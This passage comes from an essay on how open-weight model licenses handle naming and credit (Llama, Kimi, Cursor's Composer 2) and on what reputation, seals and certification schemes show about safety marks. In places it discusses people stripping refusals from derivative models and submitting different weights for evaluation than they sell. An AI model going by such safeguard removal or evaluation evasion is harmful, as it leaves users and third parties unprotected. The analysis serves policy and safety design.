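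A company that trains an unrelated model on Llama's output and releases it must also begin that model's name with "Llama", even though the model contains none of Llama's weights. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the licenses for Llama 2 and Llama 3 didn't let people use the models' output to train other models. From Llama 3.1 onward, Meta allowed it in return for credit. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that Meta shortened the required prefix from "Llama 3" to "Llama" at the same time. A derivative's name therefore doesn't have to show which generation of Llama it came from, or whether it was built from Llama's weights.

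Meta's software policy protects the connection between a product's name and whoever is responsible for the product. The Llama rule instead gives Meta credit for other people's work, because the name of every derivative promotes Llama and the license assigns Meta all the goodwill from using the name.

### What a compulsory name does to a reputation

Goodwill is the commercial value of buyers' good impressions. A contract can assign that value to Meta, but it can't stop buyers from also forming bad impressions of Meta.

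Suppose a two-person company fine-tunes Llama to summarize hospital discharge notes and weakens its refusals without noticing. Meta's software policy would require the company to sell the product under a name like "Ward Notes", though it could add a line explaining what the product was built on. The Llama license would instead require it to call the model "Llama Ward Notes". A hospital administrator who recognizes "Llama" may think Meta made the model, or at least assume that someone at Meta has looked at it. But the license doesn't require the company to test the model or show it to Meta. If the model later gives a patient dangerous advice, the administrator will probably think less of Llama. Hugging Face lists each model under the account that uploaded it, which helps careful readers, but the administrator won't see that listing if she buys the model inside a finished product.

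Meta's requirement that derivatives use the name "Llama" also applies to people who remove safeguards on purpose. They comply if they call their model "Llama Uncensored" but not if they call the same model "Bramble". An ordinary trademark owner could plausibly complain that a name like "Llama Uncensored" suggests an official edition, but Meta would find that complaint awkward to make because it required the use of "Llama".

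Meta can object on other grounds, because its use policy is part of the license and it can end the agreement with anyone who breaks the terms. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also forbids people to present the output of tools designed for unlawful or harmful purposes as associated with Meta or Llama 4. Someone who built such a tool from Llama 4 would have to name it after Llama without presenting its output as associated with Llama. Meta would presumably reply that this person had already broken the use policy and lost the license. But a general-purpose model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for anything unlawful, so its maker could stay within the license and keep the name.

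Freecycle lost its trademarks by letting groups use them without supervision. Meta is in a better position because it has a written agreement and requires licensees to follow its brand guidelines. Those terms still give it little control over how well a derivative works, and a challenger could argue that Meta lets strangers sell under its name without checking anything. The outcome might depend on what buyers expect from a name that starts with "Llama". If they take it to mean only that the model was built from Llama, they may not expect any particular quality, and Meta would have less to control. But buyers would then learn less from the word about who vouches for a product.

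Compulsory names may improve safety. If researchers discover a flaw that Llama's derivatives inherit, a hospital running a derivative called Llama Ward Notes has a reason to check it, but might never find out about the flaw if the model were called Bramble. A line describing the model's origin would provide the same warning with less confusion. In the Neo4j case, the court accepted "unaffiliated or independent" as a description of a fork, and a license could require similar wording while keeping the original name out of the title.

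A compulsory name also can't work as a reward. Vendors run the Kubernetes conformance test because they want a name they couldn't otherwise use. Llama's license requires the maker of a derivative to use the Llama name whether or not the model is any good.

In August 2026, Meta released a model without these terms, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the license a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". People who modify Muse Glimmer can name their versions as they choose. But in October, Meta announced a much larger model under a custom license with limited commercial terms, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

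### Moonshot's display clauses

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, asks for credit only from large commercial products. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for the Kimi K2 models, is the MIT text with one added paragraph about displaying the name. The longer license published with *Kimi-K3* in July 2026 also regulates companies that sell access to the model.

| Situation | Kimi K2 license | Kimi K3 license |
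|---|---|---|
| A commercial product has more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue | Display "Kimi K2" prominently in the product | Display "Kimi K3" prominently in the product |
| A company sells access to models, and its group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months | No added duty | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |
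| A company uses the model only internally | No exemption | Exempt from both duties |
| A company uses the model through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner" | No exemption | Exempt from both duties |

The rule about selling access applies to companies whose customers can send the model their own requests or fine-tune it, but not to companies that build the model into a particular feature of their own product. The revenue limit counts everything the company and its affiliates earn, so a big cloud provider needs an agreement even if its AI business is tiny. Both duties also cover derivatives of the model.

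Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), which compares the two licenses, gives Moonshot some praise for consistently describing K3 as "open weight" rather than "open source".

Moonshot's approach causes less confusion than Meta's. The credit appears in the product, so the derivative can have its own name, and a hobbyist or a small company will never reach the thresholds. But a user who sees "Kimi K3" on the screen may still assume the model behaves like Moonshot's. The clause doesn't require the company to disclose that it has retrained the model or explain how.

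The K3 license exempts businesses from both the display requirement and the separate agreement if they use the model through a certified inference partner (a company that runs the model for others). This gives businesses a reason to choose a certified host, and hosts a reason to seek certification. Moonshot could use this incentive to protect safeguards by refusing to certify any host that removed them, but the license doesn't mention safeguards or explain what partners have to do. The incentive would also be weak if companies decided that the license was unenforceable, because they could then ignore both requirements without using a certified partner.

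### How Cursor came to credit Kimi

On March 19, 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. Its launch post gave prices and test scores and described the model as "frontier-level". According to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), the post didn't mention that Cursor had built Composer 2 on another company's model.

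Within a day, users had found references to Kimi and pressed Cursor to explain, and Moonshot was responding publicly by March 20. The blog post *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* recounts that several Moonshot employees wrote that Cursor hadn't asked the company for a license, then deleted their statements. People began to speculate that Cursor had hurriedly paid.

Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, and added that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final version. Co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that it "was a miss" to leave Kimi out of the post. In a statement from its official account, reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation. It explained that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized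 commercial partnership".

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published the same month, identifies Kimi K2.5 as the base model. The team chose it after comparing candidates on their coding knowledge, their ability to keep track of a program's state, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code.

It isn't clear that Cursor broke any rule. If its product earned more than $20 million a month, the standard K2 terms would have required it to display "Kimi K2" on the product's screen, and a mention in a blog post would not have been enough. But the partnership may have had its own terms. The K3 license would exempt a similar arrangement through a certified partner from the display clause, so a company in Cursor's position might not have to credit Moonshot publicly.

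Embarrassment got Moonshot its credit faster than any lawsuit could have. Cursor was unusually exposed to embarrassment because it sells to programmers, who are good at finding traces of another model and likely to care about them, and because its executives answer questions under their own names. Admitting the omission was also easy, since Cursor didn't have to withdraw or change the model. None of this applies to someone who uploads a derivative anonymously.

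Disclosing a model's origin can cause problems for a company later. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, reports that Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. The committees published this in November. The Trump administration was also considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Some customers evidently want to know where a model came from, but a company that expects to lose those customers by telling them has more reason not to disclose it.

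Knowing that Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5 doesn't tell us whether it still refuses the same requests. Cursor trained Kimi further on a large dataset, mostly code, and then rewarded it for doing well on programming tasks. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so Composer 2 might refuse less than Kimi K2.5 did. Moonshot's license didn't require Cursor to check.

A similar question came up about RakutenAI-3.0, which the Japanese company Rakuten released under Apache 2.0. According to its model card (Rakuten, 2026), the model has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active at a time. Both figures match DeepSeek's V3 exactly, and users reported that the configuration file identified the architecture as DeepSeek's. In the card, Rakuten credits "the best from the open-source community" but doesn't name DeepSeek. Another company could in principle build a model of the same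 design from scratch, but identical numbers would be a strange coincidence. Rakuten also warns that the model may produce unsafe outputs and asks users to add their own safeguards. Without DeepSeek's name, a user who wanted to check the underlying model's safety test results wouldn't know whose results to look up.

### How often the required notice survives

Permissive licenses have a modest naming rule of their own, which requires anyone who redistributes the work to keep the copyright notice and the license text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked how often people follow this rule. In the paper, "permissive washing" means labeling something as free to use while leaving out the documents that grant the permission.

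As in its work on use restrictions, the team traced chains from a dataset to a model to an application. It started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and found 124,278 chains, excluding applications that nobody had starred on GitHub. In 28,724 of the chains, all three parts were labeled with a permissive license (MIT, Apache 2.0 or the 3-Clause BSD License). The researchers searched each part of those chains for the full license text, allowing for small differences, and for a notice naming a copyright holder. They checked the files where these normally appear.

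Of the 4,077 models, 4.2% had the license text and 4.8% had a copyright notice. Only 3.2% had both, compared with 74.2% of applications. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that much of this difference comes from the websites. Programmers on GitHub are used to adding a license file, whereas Hugging Face asks for a label on the model card, and people seem to stop there. Large organizations weren't more careful. Of 462 models and datasets from the 15 most-followed verified organizations in the sample, seven had both. Google's widely used BERT model came with the license text but without a named copyright holder.

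The researchers then took the few models that had both documents and looked for each model's notice in the applications that use it. They found the notice in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75%.

That figure probably overstates how many people break the license. The search matched only the notice's exact wording, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, so an application that credited the developer in other words counted as a failure. Here too, applications that download the weights without redistributing them may not owe a notice. The sample also includes only well-documented public projects, and the team didn't check whether notices pass from one model to its derivatives.

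The 3.2% figure is harder to explain away because it concerns what model makers put in their own folders. Jewitt and colleagues argue that people who rely on a permissive label without the license text may be using the work outside the license. That legal risk is smaller if copyright doesn't protect weights, but the missing notice still makes a model harder to identify. Most models in this sample had no notice to begin with, so their developers have less reason to worry that one will stay attached to a version without safeguards and bring them undeserved blame. But users also have one less way to trace a model to its source. Only 29.6% of the models on Hugging Face declared a base model, though many of the rest may not have had one.

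Moonshot noticed the missing credit because Cursor was famous enough for strangers to investigate. Few of the applications in the audit will attract that much attention.

### Full credit, no safeguards

Suppose a large company removes Kimi K3's refusals and offers the result to the public as an unrestricted assistant, which passes 100 million monthly users. The company satisfies the license's display clause by putting "Kimi K3" on the screen. It must still obey the law, but neither the K3 license nor the K2 license forbids removing the refusals. If it had started from Llama 3.2 instead, it would have to put "Llama" at the front of the model's name, obey Meta's use policy and, depending on its size, ask Meta for a separate license. The Llama agreement would still not require it to keep the refusals or measure what was left of them. Under Meta's software policy, the company would only have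 to choose another name.

The developer could write a license that requires anyone who distributes a derivative to run a specified safety test and publish the result beside the credit. Outsiders could easily see if the result was missing, so a well-known company that skipped the test would risk the kind of embarrassment Cursor faced. A false result would be harder to spot, because outsiders would have to run the test themselves, whereas Cursor's users only had to notice another model's name.

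For now, developers who want protections to outlast a release rely on how they train the model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because it was releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, before releasing it. Further training can undo either measure, but anyone who wants to make K3.1 Pro better at hacking will have to find suitable data and train the model on it, whatever they call the result.

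## When does the risk of losing a good name keep a seller honest?

A seller has a financial reason to keep a promise when breaking it would cost more in future business than it saves today. This requires that a good name earn the seller extra money, that buyers find out about cheating often enough, and that a cheater be unable to start again under a new name. Safety promises about open-weight models can fail all three conditions. Other industries have tried to compensate for weak reputations with seals, grades and voluntary codes, and researchers have measured how well several of these worked.

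### How hidden quality drives out good products

Sellers usually know more about a product than buyers do. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show that this can stop trade entirely. Suppose cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, so all cars sell at the same price. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars have a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. Cutting the price makes the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, which lowers the average again, so no car sells at any price.

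Akerlof concluded that dishonesty hurts honest businesses as well as cheated buyers, because it drives those businesses out of the market. A company that fine-tunes a model for hospitals might pay for careful tests to check that the refusals still work. If a hospital administrator can't distinguish its model from one whose maker skipped the tests, she has no reason to pay extra, and the company may not recover the cost of the tests.

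One remedy is a guarantee, which moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. Permissive licenses leave the risk with the buyer by providing the work "as is" and disclaiming all warranties, so a buyer who wants a guarantee has to get it separately. Another remedy is a brand name, which gives disappointed customers what Akerlof called "a means of retaliation" because they know whose products to avoid next time.

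### How much a good name has to be worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that retaliation keeps a seller honest. They left out courts and regulators and assumed that managers care only about money. They also assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer hears about it and stops buying.

The firm may still cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, because an honest firm can then expect no extra profit in future years and gives up nothing by cheating today. Customers can rely on the firm only if they pay enough above cost that it wants to keep their business.

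A simplified example with invented figures shows when the risk of losing a good name is enough to keep a seller honest. Suppose a company sells a fine-tuned model and earns a premium of *m* dollars a year because customers trust its safety claims. It could save *s* dollars a year by secretly skipping the safety work. If it does, customers have a probability *d* of finding out each year, and once they do, the company permanently loses both the premium and the saving. The company discounts future money at a yearly rate *r*.

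If the company cheats for one year, it gains *s*. It also takes a chance, *d*, of losing every later premium. A payment of *m* each year, starting next year and continuing forever, is worth *m* ÷ *r* today. The expected loss is therefore *d* × *m* ÷ *r*, and honesty pays if this is at least as large as *s*. Rearranging gives the condition:

*m* ≥ *r* × *s* ÷ *d*

The answer is the same if the company plans to keep cheating until somebody notices. When detection is certain, *d* is 1 and the premium only has to reach *r* × *s*. Klein and Leffler's condition reduces to almost the same one if the cheating company's sales don't change.

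The table shows the smallest premium that would keep the company honest if it could save $2 million a year and discounted the future at 10%.

| Yearly chance that customers find out | Yearly premium needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $200,000 |
| 50% | $400,000 |
| 10% | $2 million |
| 2% | $10 million |

If the chance of detection is 10%, the company needs a yearly premium as large as the saving from cheating to have reason to stay honest. A premium of $2 million a year is worth $20 million today, so a 10% chance of losing it has an expected cost of $2 million, the same amount that cheating saves.

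A company that badly needs cash, or expects to close soon, cares less about future premiums. If it discounted the future at 50% instead of 10%, it would need a premium of $10 million a year to stay honest, at the same 10% chance of detection. A young company racing to launch before its money runs out may therefore take risks with its name that an older one wouldn't.

The condition also leaves out a cheating firm's temptation to produce more while customers are still paying the high price, which Klein and Leffler considered. They showed that a high enough price still keeps the firm honest unless cheating would increase its sales enormously. At an interest rate of 5%, the increase would have to be more than 20 times what the honest firm would sell. A factory could hardly expand that much, but a company selling copies of a file could if it found the customers.

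High prices attract competitors, who spend money to win customers. Klein and Leffler argued that some of this spending keeps firms honest. If a firm pays for advertising or a conspicuous sign that would be worthless without its good name, customers can see that it has something to lose. Assets the firm could use elsewhere don't provide the same assurance. By that standard, an expensive training run is a poor guarantee of a developer's honesty, because the weights would be just as useful under another name.

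### Sellers with nothing to lose

An anonymous uploader who gives a model away earns no premium, so *m* is zero. The condition then fails however small the saving, even if everyone finds out the next day. Klein and Leffler avoided this problem by assuming that customers know who the sellers are and that a disgraced firm can't return to the same industry under a new name. But on a site like Hugging Face, an uploader can open another account in minutes.

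A well-known developer may have a valuable name and still have little to lose by neglecting safety. The premium in the condition includes only the income that depends on keeping the safety promise. If customers chose the model because it was fast and cheap, they may stay after learning that its refusals are weak. A premium is also harder to earn on a free product, so a developer that releases weights under the MIT License has to earn it indirectly, for example by hosting the model for customers or selling support.

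Buyers also pay more readily for their own protection than for the safety of strangers. A hospital might pay extra for a model that keeps patient records private, but probably not for one that won't help a hacker attack somebody else's computers. The premium for refusals that mainly protect strangers could be close to zero even if detection were certain.

Besides customers, a developer may want the support of investors, employees and governments. These groups may care about harm to strangers, so the developer could lose a lot after a public disaster. Those pressures are real for large companies, though they are harder to measure than lost sales and weaker for little-known small companies.

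A maker known for removing safeguards also has a reputation to lose, because its users would go elsewhere if it secretly left the refusals in. That risk keeps the maker honest, but the promise it has to keep is the opposite of the original developer's. Better public testing would even help this maker prove that the refusals were gone.

### When many sellers share a name

A company that is the sole owner of its name suffers all the harm when it damages that name. If a hundred companies share the name, one that cheats still keeps all the money it saves by cheating, but most of the harm falls on the other ninety-nine.

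Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) models how a group's good name depends on its members' behavior. Buyers know only part of each member's record, so they also judge members by the group's past behavior. Members would have no reason to protect the shared name if buyers knew nothing about individuals, and buyers wouldn't need it if they knew everything about them.

In the draft of the paper, Tirole (1993) worked through an example about corruption. Some people never cheat, some always do, and the rest weigh the immediate gain against the loss of trust. If cheating becomes unusually profitable for a single period, those who give in tarnish their records and have less to lose by cheating again. Buyers become suspicious of everyone in the group, including newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Newcomers then earn so little from being honest that they start cheating too, and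 the group can stay corrupt long after the original cheats have gone. A brief crackdown doesn't restore trust in the example, because buyers need to see a long enough run of good behavior.

A name that many model makers share might not keep them honest. Meta's licenses require derivatives to include "Llama" in their names, even if Meta hasn't tested them. After a few bad experiences with these derivatives, a hospital might distrust all of them, so a careful newcomer would gain little by testing its own.

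Tirole also argued that a shared name can survive if its owner can identify the members who cheat and exclude them. The buyer of a car doesn't know which worker fitted the brakes, but the manufacturer may know and can fire someone who does the job badly. Similarly, the Linux Foundation can identify and exclude a Kubernetes vendor that no longer passes the conformance test.

Restaurants provide some evidence. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but franchised branches tended to rely on the chain's good name without doing their share to maintain it. A franchise owner who cuts back on cleaning keeps the savings but shares the blame with the whole chain. They also found that restaurants had stronger incentives to stay clean in areas with more repeat customers, as Klein and Leffler's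 theory predicts.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurants to display in their windows, showing customers the hygiene grade from the latest inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Jin and Leslie, reports that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene when choosing where to eat, and fewer people went to the hospital with foodborne illnesses. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants didn't fully explain the drop in illnesses, which suggests that kitchens also became cleaner.

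The result about illness hasn't held up. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and estimated a 20% fall in hospitalizations. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) added more hospital records and data on illnesses that doctors had to report. With better data and methods, the effect disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades came in, so illness there was bound to look lower afterwards. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent improvement in neighboring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

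The reanalysis does not overturn the findings about scores and customers. Diners want to avoid food poisoning and can easily read a card in the window, so it makes sense that restaurants tried harder to earn a good grade. But a better grade doesn't necessarily mean fewer sick customers. Restaurants may have concentrated on whatever earned points, or inspectors may have become more generous once a grade could hurt a business.

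Chains and regular customers had given Los Angeles restaurants a reason to keep clean for years, yet the cards still improved hygiene significantly. Jin and Leslie concluded in their 2009 paper that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

Los Angeles sent its own inspectors into kitchens, whereas TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, relied mainly on the site operators' own reports. Microsoft, eBay and some makers of unwanted advertising software all displayed its seal.

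Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked whether TRUSTe's seal helped people find trustworthy sites. He matched TRUSTe's list of members with SiteAdvisor's data on about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software signed up at each site with a different email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

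SiteAdvisor found 50 of the 924 certified sites untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified sites. The difference remained when Edelman considered only sites that offered downloads or email sign-ups, which have more ways to fail. A seal is a good sign only if it is more common among trustworthy sites than among untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, the TRUSTe seal was less common among trustworthy sites (about 17 in every 10,000) than among untrustworthy ones (about 38 in every 10,000).

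Edelman attributed this to adverse selection, in which the people who most want something are often those a careful seller would turn away. A dishonest site gains more from a seal than a site that customers already trust, so if the checks are easy to pass, dishonest sites will apply in large numbers. TRUSTe's checks seem to have been easy to pass. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years, and none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led it to require any change from a member.

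The membership also seems to have gotten worse over time. None of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 failed the later tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman had no records of the sites' behavior in earlier years, so he assumed it hadn't changed. The pattern is consistent with good early members building the seal's reputation and worse sites benefiting from it later.

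Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's tests measured spam and harmful software more than compliance with TRUSTe's privacy rules, and a site could follow those rules and still send hundreds of emails a week. After an early version of the study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) replied that its standards were strict, that an average of 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to make changes first. That shows TRUSTe did some checking, but the untrustworthy sites had still passed.

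Edelman suggested that customers could go on trusting a useless seal for years because some people learn slowly and others never find out what a seal means. Websites could easily test whether displaying TRUSTe's seal brought in more registrations, and hundreds kept renewing it at up to $7,999 a year. TRUSTe collected fees only from the companies it certified, so it earned no fee by turning one away.

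The FTC (2015) approved a final order against TRUSTe over allegations that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges TRUSTe's Certified Privacy Seals Misled Consumers* noted that the order didn't mention any consequences for the companies that had displayed the seal. TRUSTe was itself a seller whose customers couldn't easily check its work, so the condition for honesty applied to it too. It could save the cost of reviews for years before anyone with the power to punish it acted.

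A competitor did better with stricter checks. The BBBOnLine privacy seal required applicants to join a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, which had its own rules, and to meet about three dozen privacy requirements. SiteAdvisor's tests found only 3 of its 287 certified sites untrustworthy, although the numbers were too small for Edelman to rule out luck. BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000, so charging applicants doesn't by itself make a seal worthless. But its detailed reviews led to a backlog, and the scheme reported just 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants.

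### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans who didn't live near a chemical plant tended to blame the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. Chemical companies faced the problem Tirole described, since one careless company could ruin the reputation they all shared.

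Their trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It listed more than 100 management practices for matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Companies set their own targets and reported their own progress. The association threatened to expel persistent offenders, but it hadn't expelled anyone for breaking the code by the time King and Lenox studied the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

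King and Lenox used government records of toxic releases from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and industry. Companies with higher emissions than similar firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. After the program began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than nonmembers did.

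The evidence that the program made companies worse is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's or facility's fixed characteristics, the difference between members and nonmembers was no longer statistically significant. Emissions across the industry also fell by nearly half over the period. The study better supports the more modest conclusion that joining didn't speed up the improvement.

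But the program may have protected the companies' reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to the others grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry set up its program. King and Lenox had already pointed out that the companies were protecting both their reputation and the clean air they shared with everyone. Concern for their reputation had prompted them to act, and they could improve it without cleaning the air.

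Responsible Care looks better in a study of accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, followed 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Because careful companies might have been more likely to join, they estimated the effect of membership using pressure from pollution regulators, which affected whether a company joined but should not have affected accidents at a particular plant. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. Comparing members with similar nonmembers gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods found a benefit, but its size remains very uncertain.

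The difference between accidents and pollution makes sense if companies respond to the harm they suffer themselves. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, injures its workers and appears on the news. Routine emissions mostly affect the neighbors, who may never learn which plant made them ill. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free riding among the main problems for programs of this kind, because a company doesn't bear all the consequences of failing to do its part.

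Critics had blamed the lack of outside checks. An industry representative replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had replaced the old codes and added a security program with third-party verification. From 2005, members needed outside certification that they followed Responsible Care.

This change let researchers test whether independent checks would make the program effective. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with nonmembers at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. These results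 don't rule out a small benefit, but they suggest there wasn't a large one.

The content of the standard may explain why. Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out in *Management-Based Strategies* that Responsible Care requires managers to assess the risks, write an emergency plan, train employees and inform the community, but doesn't set a level of safety that a plant must reach. An auditor can confirm that a company has done all of this without learning whether the plant is any safer. A safety mark that only required a developer to have a testing policy would have the same defect.

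King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with a program run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of companies that operate American nuclear plants. Twice, the institute shared its assessment of a plant with the government regulator, which inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged this program highly successful. The operators were few, faced limited competition and had what he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". These advantages are rare elsewhere, and makers of derivative models have none of them.

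### A certified implant with the wrong silicone

Buyers who care about their own safety can still fail to notice that a seller is cheating. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with a CE mark, which the European Union requires for medical devices sold there. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. But PIP was secretly filling many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, and by then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

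A German patient later sued TÜV Rheinland, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland (2017). According to the judgment, TÜV visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected PIP's business records or had anyone examine the implants. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The court held that European rules did not impose a general duty on certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to investigate only when there was evidence of a problem.

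PIP knew when the auditors were coming, so each of the eight audits may have added very little to the chance of detection. Patients and surgeons couldn't inspect the silicone themselves, and the certificate gave them a reason not to worry. European law now requires certifiers of medical devices to carry out surprise audits.

The same trick would be even easier with a model, because a company could submit one set of weights for evaluation and sell another, and the two files would look alike to a customer. Checking that the evaluators had tested the file being sold would matter as much as the quality of the test.

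### Why ISO 14001 did better

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. Adopting it is voluntary, and like Responsible Care, it sets no limit on emissions. An outside auditor checks that a site has a working system for setting goals and measuring progress.

In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Facilities with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than those without one. The difference remained after they accounted for each facility's earlier emissions and legal compliance, and tried to correct for the possibility that improving facilities were more likely to apply. Such corrections are never perfect, so some of the difference may still reflect which managers chose to join.

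The result is surprising because the penalties were mild, hence the "weak swords" in the title. Outside audits may not explain it, since they made no detectable difference to Responsible Care. One possible explanation is that managers had to earn certification for their individual site, whereas a chemical company adopted Responsible Care as part of joining its trade association. Some large customers, including Ford and General Motors, also asked their suppliers for ISO 14001, so a supplier that lost its certificate could have lost business. Government regulators also already oversaw everyone in the study.

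### What separates the successes from the failures

PIP had an independent auditor, and Responsible Care's members eventually did too, but that was not enough. In Los Angeles, inspectors looked at the kitchen itself, and customers could see the result before they sat down. Auditors who read a company's procedures, or arrive when it expects them, may barely raise the chance of detection.

The schemes that changed behavior also dealt with harm that the buyer or seller wanted to avoid. Diners don't want food poisoning, and chemical companies don't want their plants to explode. ISO 14001 is the main exception, since clean air mostly benefits people outside the transaction. Pressure from large customers and regulators may have provided the incentive that ordinary buyers didn't.

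Somebody also had to be willing to act on a bad result. King, who had studied the chemical industry, wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programs discipline members through the power of outside organizations or the threat of government regulation. They also evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and have a way to revise their rules. TRUSTe seldom revoked a seal, while the nuclear institute could turn to a regulator with the power to close a plant.

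Open-weight models are easier to test than silicone implants or websites' privacy practices, because anyone with the file and enough computing power can test them as often as they like without telling the maker. That could make detection much more likely than it was for the implant maker PIP. But a customer who buys a derivative inside a finished product often can't get the file. And the maker of a free derivative may have no price premium to lose when the test results come out.

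## What would a safety mark for open-weight models have to prove?

A trustworthy safety mark would have to prove that a particular set of files passed a stated test and that the customer is using those files. Software can already tie a mark to exact files easily. Proving that the files are safe is much harder, because a test can only cover a sample of what people might ask, and anyone can change an open-weight model afterwards. None of the main AI certification schemes tracks a model's derivatives.

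### Tying the mark to exact files

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one weight gives a completely different one. If a certifier publishes the hashes of the files it tested, anyone who downloads the model can hash their own copy and compare the results.

This helps only if the published hashes came from the certifier, which a digital signature can show. The certifier signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a free tool for signing models this way. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, wrote that sites such as Hugging Face gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what its developers had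 meant to train.

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers them all with one signature. The signing tool computes a hash for each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. The user's computer then checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list, so the check fails if any of the files has been altered.

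According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models and tells users to confirm, before checking the signature, that nobody has added, removed or modified any files.

A signature can also cover more than a file's contents. The coalition's paper describes signed claims about how a model was made and about its properties, such as its score on a test. A safety mark would be a claim about a property. Someone other than the developer can sign such a claim, so a certifier could attach its mark to a model without the developer's help.

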